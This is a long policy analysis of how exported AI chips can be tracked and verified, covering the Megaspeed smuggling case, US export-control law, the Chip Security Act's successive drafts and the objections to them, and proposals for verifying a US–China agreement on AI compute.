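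Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time as long as Megaspeed itself was not Chinese. Alibaba reportedly also lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Location checks would have revealed none of this. They would have helped with the missing chips, because any that were running could have replied from their declared sites, and inspectors would have had to look only for those that didn't reply. But Nvidia had no such system for these chips, and those in crates could not have replied anyway.

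On 23 November 2026, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six related firms to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything covered by the EAR, and BIS will presume against granting one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the rule but did not say that any had occurred. The listing makes it harder for Megaspeed to get more chips but does not help locate the ones it already has.

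Liang (2026) reports in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that the Singaporean and American investigations of the company are continuing. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and denies smuggling.

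A layered scheme could have narrowed the dispute much earlier. By late 2024 Commerce had opened an investigation and its inspectors had reportedly seen the crates, but it did not ask Nvidia for sales records until May 2025. A registry would have combined those records with customs data as the chips arrived, and an installation deadline would have produced a list of serial numbers for the overdue chips in the sealed crates. Someone at BIS would still have had to act on that list. House Democrats have asked the Commerce Department whether officials halted or transferred the Megaspeed inquiry. EconoTimes notes that the Justice Department did not allege wrongdoing by Commerce officials or Nvidia in its statement.

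### Undeclared sites

Most of these checks begin with something a company has declared, such as a building, a customer or a list of chips. But an inspector can check everything at a declared site correctly and still learn nothing about a secret one. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the IAEA used to rely heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's clandestine nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

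The IAEA then moved to what it calls a state-level approach, in which it adjusts its inspections based on a broad range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities.

The same blind spot would lower the detection rates calculated earlier. If the three checks together catch 86 percent of diverted chips that are in the registry, but a third of diverted chips never entered it, the checks catch only 57 percent of all diverted chips. Better cameras or more landmark servers would not help detect the unregistered third.

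Investigators have to look elsewhere for signs of those chips. They can, for example, check whether a country could run all the chips it has supposedly bought. Grunewald applies this test to OBON, a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. The comparison doesn't prove that the servers left the country, but anyone could have made it without OBON's cooperation.

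Investigators can also start in China. Using government records from July 2025 to January 2026, Kondi found Chinese universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Trade data also showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At the same price, those shipments would contain only about 450 chips, a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled. Such public records are no use for counting smuggled chips, but they supply leads that don't depend on smugglers' own declarations.

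A single machine can provide such a lead. After a server with banned Nvidia chips was found in Shanghai, its maker, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the server to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026). With a chip registry, BIS could look up the last company that had accepted responsibility for the server, then inspect the other chips registered to that company, including any that no check had flagged.

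## What the law allows, and the dispute over mandatory tracking

With a chip registry, BIS could work out which company to inspect, but it would still need a way to make that company cooperate. Its leverage can come from a law or regulation, the conditions of a licence, or a contract between the seller and the buyer.

| Source of authority | Whom it binds | What it can require | What a firm risks by refusing |
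| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statute and regulation | Anyone in any country who handles a covered chip | Licences, records and lawful resale | Fines, prosecution and loss of access to American goods |
| Licence conditions | The licence holder, and buyers who accept the conditions | Most things that BIS considers relevant, such as inspections | Loss of the licence, as well as the penalties above |
| Seller's contract | Only those who sign it | Whatever the buyer will agree to | Loss of support and future supplies, or a lawsuit |

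Licence conditions are the quickest tool for BIS to use, because it can write them without a new law or rule. It could, for example, approve a Malaysian data centre's next order only if the operator accepts unannounced inspections. But conditions apply only to sales that need a licence, which excludes sales to American-owned data centres in Malaysia.

A contract can require more than the law does, because a buyer may agree to almost anything to get chips. For example, Nvidia has demanded that foreign cloud companies use Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced this demand along with wider restrictions on foreign sales. However, if a reseller leaves such terms out of its own contracts, the final buyer is not bound by them. The seller may also choose not to enforce the contract, to avoid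 losing a large customer.

### How US law follows a chip abroad

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover American goods, foreign goods with enough controlled American parts, and some foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. The provision covering this last group, the foreign direct product rule, matters most for AI chips. The Asian factories that make most of Nvidia's chips rely on American technology, so the EAR cover a chip that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States.

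Other governments have objected to this kind of claim. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, and that their origin gave Washington no authority over European firms. The administration dropped the restrictions about five months later.

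Even where a government accepts the claim, American officials can't enforce it there without permission. International law forbids a state to exercise its powers on another state's territory unless that state allows it, a principle that the Permanent Court of International Justice set out in the *Lotus* case of 1927. A BIS officer in Johor therefore can't enter a data centre unless the operator agrees, and even then the Malaysian government can forbid the visit. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges such visits under a 2004 understanding with Washington.

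An auditor working for the seller is in a simpler position, since companies routinely inspect one another's premises. An accredited auditor who reported to BIS would fall in between, because a host government might treat the auditor as effectively an American official, or use secrecy laws to stop the auditor from taking records abroad. Accredited auditors would therefore do more to ease the shortage of inspectors than to reduce the need for consent.

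Checking a chip's location by timing its replies requires no site visit, which is a legal advantage as well as a practical one. A landmark server in Singapore can exchange messages with a chip in Johor without an official crossing the border. The host government could still forbid local companies to answer.

A cooperative host government can also act under its own law. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to export or transship American AI chips, which gives its officers grounds to stop a shipment without relying on the EAR. Malaysia's cooperation probably helps BIS with inspections there more than any new power Congress could grant.

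### When a foreign company refuses

Refusing a visit isn't necessarily an offence. If a licence requires the operator to accept inspections, a refusal breaches the licence and BIS can impose a penalty. Otherwise, BIS can respond mainly by restricting future supplies.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security can start by delaying the operator's next licence. It can also put the company on the Unverified List, which bars suppliers from using licence exceptions and requires them to get a signed end-use statement before sending the company other goods covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Entity List and the Denied Persons List impose harsher restrictions.

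Sometimes an operator is willing to be checked but its government blocks the check. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS starts moving a company to the Unverified List if the host government has blocked a check for 60 days, and to the Entity List after another 60. That December, BIS took 25 Chinese parties off the Unverified List after completing checks on them, and moved nine Russian ones to the Entity List because Russia had prevented checks. China still had a lot of American trade to protect, whereas sanctions had already cut off much of Russia's. The same pressure should work fairly well on Malaysia or Singapore.

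If BIS can show a violation, it can fine the company up to twice the value of the transaction or about $300,000 before adjustment for inflation, whichever is greater. The 1,000 chips in the Malaysian example would cost about $32 million, so the maximum fine would be about $64 million. BIS may struggle to collect the money from a company with no American assets.

The harsher measures also use up BIS's leverage. A company on the Entity List can no longer hope to get a licence easily by allowing an inspection, although it can ask to be removed from the list. If BIS mainly wants to find missing chips, it may do better to insist on an inspection before listing the company.

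### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory for most exports of AI chips. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025. Huizenga put forward a detailed version in June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The December text may differ in places from the June version.

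The June version covers the AI chips and servers already under export controls, plus close equivalents, if their makers design or market them for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors, network switch chips and any chips inside the United States.

Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to another country that the Commerce Secretary names. Despite the name, it need not be part of the chip. The text lists these options:

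- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic declarations by an American company, or by another that the Secretary considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- timing checks through a trusted landmark server
- anything else that the Secretary decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The Secretary can require different mechanisms for different regions and companies, so BIS could insist on timing checks in Southeast Asia and accept declarations elsewhere. The text calls these declarations "attestations", but they are statements by people, not cryptographic attestations. An American company has to certify that it keeps continuous control of its chips, including their repair and disposal. This option suits the large American cloud companies. A Malaysian competitor that BIS doesn't consider reliable would have to accept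 inspectors or timing checks.

The requirement applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands. A chip already in a foreign data centre would therefore not be covered until its next sale, which a smuggler won't report. However, the Act would also allow, but not require, the Secretary to create a chip registry and to demand the necessary information from anyone involved in making, selling, transporting or guarding the chips.

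Chips that BIS has licensed for China would also need a tracking mechanism. Because some H200s could be in Shanghai legally, whoever ran the location check would need a list of the licensed chips to tell whether a reply from there was cause for concern.

The original bill required licence holders to tell BIS if they had "credible information" about a diversion. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 was broader. Companies would have to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden country, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes this requirement in full. It would cover a mechanism that had stopped responding for a prolonged period, so a seller could no longer avoid the duty by not looking for diversions. In the June version, the Commerce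 Department's final rule "may" include this duty, whereas in the March version it would. The department could therefore leave the duty out, and BIS might not hear about failed checks.

The June text also states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch (a way to disable a chip remotely), geofencing (making a chip stop or slow down outside an approved area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. Petrie's chips with an expiring allowance fall under at least two of these categories, so the Act would not direct the Secretary to require them. However, the Act would not ban such requirements, because it leaves the Secretary's other export-control powers untouched. Opponents worry that a later administration could use those powers.

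Breaking the requirements would count as a violation of the 2018 export control law and carry the same penalties. The Secretary could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and harmed national security, and if existing powers had failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips not covered by the Act. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

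### From the first bill to the defence bill

The text became more flexible as it moved through Congress:

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What it requires | Location verification | Any approved mechanism, "to the maximum extent practicable" | Any approved mechanism, as far as it fits the Secretary's own recommendations |
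| Reports to BIS | Compulsory, on credible information | Compulsory, when a check fails | Optional |
| First review of stronger mechanisms | After one year | After two years | After two years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if appropriate | Optional | Optional |

The most important change in the June text is that a company could comply without any location check on the chip itself. The text also now ties the requirement to what the Secretary recommends to Congress, so a Secretary could still impose a strict regime, but could also recommend little and require no more than that.

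If the president signed the June version on 31 December 2026, the recommendations would be due in late July 2027 and proposed regulations in late September. The first requirement would follow by the end of 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030. Nvidia will probably have replaced Blackwell with several newer generations by then.

In 2025 Huizenga drafted an amendment to add the Chip Security Act to that year's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025), but the Act did not become law that year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). A unanimous vote is unusual for a bill that the semiconductor industry opposed. In July the Senate's version of the next defence bill looked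 likely to include the Act, according to a news report on the website of Senator Banks's office (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Lawmakers were still negotiating in November.

The final House text of the defence bill, which a senior House Republican released on 8 December, includes the Act and two other chip measures. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within days. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signed off on the three measures the week before, just ahead of Jensen Huang's hearing. Criticism of Huang from both parties then pushed lawmakers to back the package, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026). The Act had not become law as of 9 December, but its chances are good because Congress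 nearly always passes the annual defence bill.

One of the other measures would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Chris McGuire told Reuters that the package would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The Chip Security Act's own requirement wouldn't cover remote access, because it concerns chips that have gone to the wrong country.

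### Which objections apply to which method

Much of the criticism dates from the 2025 bill and assumes that chips would report their own location. The later versions also allow audits and company declarations, so some of the objections now apply to only one of the permitted methods.

| Objection | Site audits | Company declarations | Timing checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers gain a new way into the chip | No | No | Yes |
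| Thieves could steal the central record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders learn trade secrets | Yes, unless the auditor is careful | Very little | Very little, unless the software also sends usage data |
| Foreign buyers lose trust | Yes | Yes, if only American companies qualify | Yes |
| Nobody has tested the method on this scale | No, though inspectors are scarce | No | Yes |
| A chip in the right place may have the wrong user | Yes | Partly, because the company keeps control | Yes |

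### New security holes

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group, argues that a location feature could make chips less secure everywhere. American agencies, hospitals and armed forces use the same chip models as foreign data centres. Attackers who found a flaw in the feature might locate sensitive systems or even shut them down. The Center was also worried about the Senate's 2025 bill because it ordered a study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips, and that study could have led to a kill switch.

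The June text partly addresses this, because it doesn't direct the Secretary to require kill switches, hardware changes or anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. A timing check also requires much less control over the chip than a shutdown system does, because the chip doesn't have to accept commands from the landmark server.

Some risk remains, because new firmware can contain mistakes and an isolated data centre would have to connect to the outside. Nvidia would probably put the same firmware on chips for American customers, even though the Act doesn't apply to them, since maintaining two versions costs more. It could leave the feature off by default in the United States. Audits would suit operators that must stay offline better, and the Act would let BIS accept them.

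The Center compares the plan with the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to read them. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious design flaw that let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The Center wrongly describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor. Clipper is therefore a better warning about users evading a control than about outsiders breaking in through it. Its purpose was also more dangerous than that of a location check, which gives nobody the means to decrypt a customer's data.

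The central record is a more serious worry, and it would exist whichever method BIS chose. A list of every large foreign AI data centre, with its owner and number of chips, would interest spies, thieves and competitors. BIS could reduce the damage from a leak by storing owners' names separately from serial numbers and by keeping only a rough location for most chips. But inspectors need addresses, so somebody has to hold the complete record.

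### Privacy and trade secrets

A site audit reveals the most, because the auditor sees the building's layout, the number of chips and perhaps the names of customers, any of which a competitor would like to know. A timing check shows only roughly where a chip is. The June text extends the 2018 law's confidentiality rules to the information BIS would collect, which limits what officials may disclose. It does less to reassure a foreign company that doesn't want the US government to have the information at all.

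Tracking may also conflict with the laws of countries that require companies to keep certain data within their borders or restrict what they may send abroad. The Commerce Department would have to explain how its regulations apply in such countries, and could allow other methods there. For example, a local auditor might inspect the records on site and send BIS only a list of discrepancies. This would satisfy more governments, but BIS would have to trust the auditor.

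### Foreign trust and the Chinese complaint

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' statements that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and documents, but published no evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips contained one. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly against backdoors and kill switches.

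Opponents of the Act can fairly say that a proposal was enough to cause Nvidia trouble in a large market, as the bill was only 11 weeks old and Nvidia did not yet offer any location service. But this also means that rejecting the Act would not remove the suspicion. Beijing had its own reasons to steer companies towards Chinese chips and would probably have found other grounds for complaint. It has continued to oppose such measures, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covers its reaction when the three chip measures moved towards the defence bill in July.

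Buyers in friendly countries matter more for judging the Act, because most of the chips it would track go to them. The Center expects some of them to switch to other suppliers, including Chinese ones, if American chips come with monitoring. That is possible in the long run, but for now they have few good alternatives. In May 2025, BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate the EAR. A government building a national AI system may still dislike depending on chips that report to a server in another country.

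The Act would require the Secretary to advise Congress on whether BIS could relax export rules for countries that receive chips with security mechanisms. A Malaysian operator might accept a timing check if it meant getting chips in weeks instead of waiting for a licence. But the Act would require only recommendations, so the operator would have to accept the check before knowing whether the rules would be relaxed.

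### Feasibility and cost

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

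Foster, who supports the bill, said that Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for confirmation. Still, his account fits what Nvidia has done since. It would be odd for Nvidia to make foreign cloud companies use Fleet Intelligence to verify where their chips are if it believed tracking was infeasible.

The association may still be right about some of its other members. Nvidia designs its own firmware, already puts keys in its chips and runs a monitoring service, whereas a smaller designer may do none of these. "Untested" also fairly describes timing checks on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may be trying to cheat. It is a much weaker objection to the Act as a whole, because auditors have long counted equipment in warehouses.

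The Center expects tracking to need extra components, more power and more processing. The June text doesn't direct the Secretary to require new hardware, and a timing check needs very little processing. If three landmarks each measured a chip 20 times a day and each signature took 5 milliseconds, the chip would spend 0.3 seconds a day on signing. The landmarks and firmware would also cost little compared with the chips they would check.

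The Center has a stronger argument when it says that a chip's location can't show whether a server in Singapore belongs to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company. But this is a weak reason to skip location checks, because supporters such as FDD Action want the Act mainly to stop smuggling, which does involve moving chips (*H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act*, 2026).

Some supporters also have money at stake. Start-ups such as Lucid Computing, which sells location verification for AI chips, would gain customers if the law required such checks, and companies that make security components or carry out audits could benefit too. Their assurances that the technology is ready deserve the same caution as the doubts of the industry association, whose members sell chips to the customers who would face the checks. BIS could settle much of the dispute over readiness by putting a few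 hundred chips in known places, having an outside team try to fake their locations, and publishing how often the team succeeded.

### Too weak as well as too strict

Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, criticises the Act as too lax because it calls for "periodic" audits without requiring surprise ones. The word doesn't rule out surprise audits, and the Commerce Department could require them in its regulations. If it doesn't, a company could satisfy the law with an audit on the same date every year.

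She also considers the deadlines far too long. The Commerce Department probably needs several months to consult companies and choose methods, but it doesn't need a full year before it requires anything. It could immediately ask for serial numbers and basic audits on sales that need a licence, then add timing checks once someone had tested them.

Her last complaint is that the record of chips is optional. She seems right about this, because each permitted method depends on knowing where each chip should be.

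## Tracking chips under an agreement between rival states

The United States can track chips abroad mainly because it controls the supply of new ones. BIS can delay a Malaysian data centre's next licence until an inspector has been inside. That threat is much weaker against China, which makes its own AI chips. A rival state would probably accept checks only under an agreement, and the checks would have to be mutual, with Chinese inspectors counting chips in Virginia and American inspectors counting them in Beijing.

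No rival states have agreed to track AI chips. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A few days earlier, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents, but the proposal left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further, proposing a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training. They consider verification a key part of the proposal because the parties don't trust each other.

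The lack of trust affects almost every check. Attestation depends on a key that the chip's maker installed, so Washington would have to trust Huawei's keys and Beijing would have to trust Nvidia's. A state's own chip engineers might also extract the keys. Delay-based location verification needs landmark servers, and Chinese agents could get access to any in China. Independent records lose much of their value too, because a government can order the carrier, the power company and the customs service to make their records match.

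### Declaring the stock

An agreement would have to begin with each side declaring the chips it already has, as states do with nuclear material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how states declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material and inspectors then regularly check those accounts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the owners and users of large groups of chips declare what they own and what they use it for. The list of what they own is less sensitive than the declaration of uses. It could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

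Declaring smuggled chips would be awkward for China, because the serial numbers would let American prosecutors trace the suppliers. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date would remove one reason to hide them, though it would also reward the smuggling.

A state that wants to evade a limit will declare fewer chips than it has, unlike a Malaysian operator that has sold its chips and claims to still have them. Checking the chips on the state's list would not reveal the hidden ones, so inspectors would have to start from the racks and look for undeclared chips. They could also check a building's design during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities, to confirm that it has no hidden rooms.

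### Counting at the factories

If both states can count new chips as they are made, neither has to rely on the other's word for how many there are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that few companies are involved in making them. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

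Inspectors could follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its data centre, and compare the suppliers' figures along the way. Suppose a chip needs six stacks of memory. If a packaging plant received 6.6 million stacks and reported one million finished chips, it would have to explain the other 600,000 stacks, enough for another 100,000 chips. Some would be in storage and some in defective products. But a plant could record good chips as defective, so inspectors would also have to monitor the scrap.

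Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for now, because secret factories are still impractical and, in the worst case, the parties could halt production. However, Koopmanschap and Barten don't discuss how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. TSMC's records would cover Nvidia's chips but not Huawei chips made in China, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

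### Six layers

Once both sides have declared their chips, each has to verify that the other's chips did the work it reported, that this work followed the rules, that the chips did nothing else, and that the other side has no hidden chips. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four points.

In their summary of the remaining work, they give no dates for the individual layers. The time estimates in the table come from *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also published in July 2025.

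| Layer | What it observes | New hardware | Time to readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in the chip | The code and data that the chip runs | Possibly, if existing chips prove insecure | Some features exist; new ones would take several years |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Yes | Perhaps several months of focused work |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Yes | Perhaps several months of focused work |
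| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff report | No | Comparatively quick |
| Interviews | Violations that staff reveal, for example by contradicting one another | No | Comparatively quick |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies, intercepts and hacking uncover | No | Already in use |

The chip's own security features would give the most complete view, but the inspecting side would have to trust hardware that its rival may have designed or tampered with. Harack and colleagues think this approach may be able to start quickly with "confidential computing", a feature of some current chips that lets two parties run an agreed test on data without either seeing the other's secrets. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, citing 55 vulnerabilities that Intel reported for 2024 in its own and AMD's related security technologies. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000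 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of this problem because both sides can inspect them and attach them to existing chips. But the two sides then have to infer what a chip is doing from external measurements. Power readings are imprecise enough that a small violation could go unnoticed. Network taps capture the data itself but have to intercept all or almost all communication, as MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) explains. The most thorough taps would also require redesigned networking equipment.

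"Several months" therefore looks optimistic for anything beyond a first version, especially since precise monitoring might need one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices. Harack and colleagues say that the difficulty and cost of the networking approach are largely unknown, and they allow a few years for a complete scheme, starting when governments make a serious effort. Baker and colleagues counted only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the leading hardware proposals, with another $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for a wider range of work.

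The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. A large AI project is hard to keep secret when hundreds of people work on it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a state can choose loyal staff and watch them closely, and it will need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the engineering.

### A data centre that neither side controls

To check what the chips ran, each side needs to examine work that the other wants to keep secret. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. In outline:

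1. Equipment in, say, a Chinese data centre computes a short code from the data and programs that its chips handle. The code reveals nothing about them but would change if they did.
2. The Americans receive the codes and later choose some of the work to check.
3. China sends the original data to the neutral data centre, where the codes confirm that nobody has altered it.
4. Computers there run the agreed tests and release only the results.

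The data stays secret as long as neither side can break into the building or its computers. The codes also provide no evidence about work that bypassed the equipment, so inspectors would still have to monitor the Chinese data centre itself.

Harack and colleagues judge that rules on what data centres compute are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. They expect verification for AI-enabled weapons to remain "limited" even then. That would make it hard to verify one of the few things the two governments have agreed on, which is that humans should stay in charge of military AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to this in November 2026, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work.

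More modest steps may come first. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It says the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

### Hardware that both sides can inspect

A longer-term proposal is to build the checks into equipment that neither side has to take on trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure containing an AI chip and a second processor that monitors it and can enforce agreed rules. The design would be open source so that anyone could look for backdoors.

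Publishing the design may not be enough, because inspectors can miss a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that the two sides could design the equipment together or each supply its own monitoring processor. With two processors, the device would lock if they disagreed, so a backdoor in one would not be enough to cheat. Duplicating the parts might raise the security cost from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent.

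Chips made before the scheme would go into a registry, and inspectors would check that nobody was stockpiling them in unregistered data centres. Some of these chips might also get the new protective enclosure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They would have to locate the chips first.

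### Hidden chips

A state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught. If inspectors would detect 95 percent of false reports about declared chips but only 20 percent of secret data centres, it will build a secret data centre, and the scheme will be only about 20 percent effective. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that successful verification depends on finding hidden capacity.

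Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but around a million. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit seems too low if a government is cheating, because it could order a known owner to move chips to a secret site. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

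How much a hidden stock of chips matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10^25 or 10^27. The table shows how long hidden chips would take to reach each limit if all worked together and each performed 10^15 operations a second at 40 percent utilisation.

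| Hidden chips | Approximate power | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

It would be tolerable for inspectors to miss a site with 10,000 chips under the loosest limit, but missing even 1,000 chips would be a serious problem under the strictest.

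Satellites can find the larger sites without the rival's permission. A building with 10,000 chips might cover only 2,000 square metres but need the kind of cooling towers that usually serve much larger buildings. In the one analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, software identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

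Power use is another clue, because data centres draw a large and steady load, though so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) finds that an industrial site using 150 megawatts could conceal 20,000 chips drawing about 30 megawatts. Inspectors would also need the electricity records, which a rival government could falsify.

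Dividing hidden chips among many small sites makes them much harder to find only if the number of possible hiding places grows faster than the number of sites used. Suppose a state hides 100,000 chips in five factories, out of 1,000 that are large enough. Inspectors would have to visit about 450 at random for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. If the state used 50 sites with 2,000 chips each, out of 10,000 possible sites, inspectors would have to visit about 580. If it used 1,000 sites out of a million possible buildings, they would have to visit about 3,000.

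More sites also mean more builders, electricians and guards who might talk. Baker and colleagues propose giving staff regular private meetings with inspectors and rewarding reports that turn out to be true. They also say that few companies know how to build undersea data centres, which satellites would struggle to see, so those companies' staff would be obvious people to ask. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale needed to train the most advanced models.

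Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the other state's consent, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. However, a government may be unwilling to reveal how it knows about a site, and its rival can dismiss an accusation that comes without evidence. A right to inspect suspected sites at short notice would help, because inspectors could confirm a tip without exposing its source.

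Outside evidence doesn't have to be certain to deter cheating. A rational state will comply if:

chance of being caught × penalty > chance of escaping × gain

If a state has a 20 percent chance of being caught, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain to deter it. Trade sanctions might deter a small violation, but they would probably not deter a state that expected a decisive military advantage.

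### How much can go uncounted

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Few factories make chips, while distributed training could let many small buildings work as one large data centre. On this view, chip accounting has to come first, because inspectors who don't know how many chips exist will monitor only the ones a state chooses to show them.

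Aarne and Petrie expect that some people will always get hold of small amounts of unregistered computing power, but they think this probably won't stop an agreement from governing the most powerful models, which need far more. Baker and colleagues likewise concentrate on projects that use thousands of chips for months.

Both views are reasonable, but for different agreements. A ban on training above 10^24 operations needs an almost complete count of chips, while a limit of 10^27 can work despite some large gaps. An agreement to test declared models for dangerous abilities could start without a full count, because testing would be useful even if a few models escaped it. The tolerable gap will also shrink over time, because better algorithms let the same chips train more capable models. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given capability forever, and see verification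 partly as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

Rival states could start counting new chips before they agree on any limit. Harack and colleagues suggest that states start by expanding their tracking of AI chips and the machines that make them, alone or with a few partners. Each government could record its own factories' output and keep the records for a later agreement. Its rival wouldn't have to believe those records immediately, but inspectors could eventually compare them with the memory makers' deliveries and the chips in data-centre racks.
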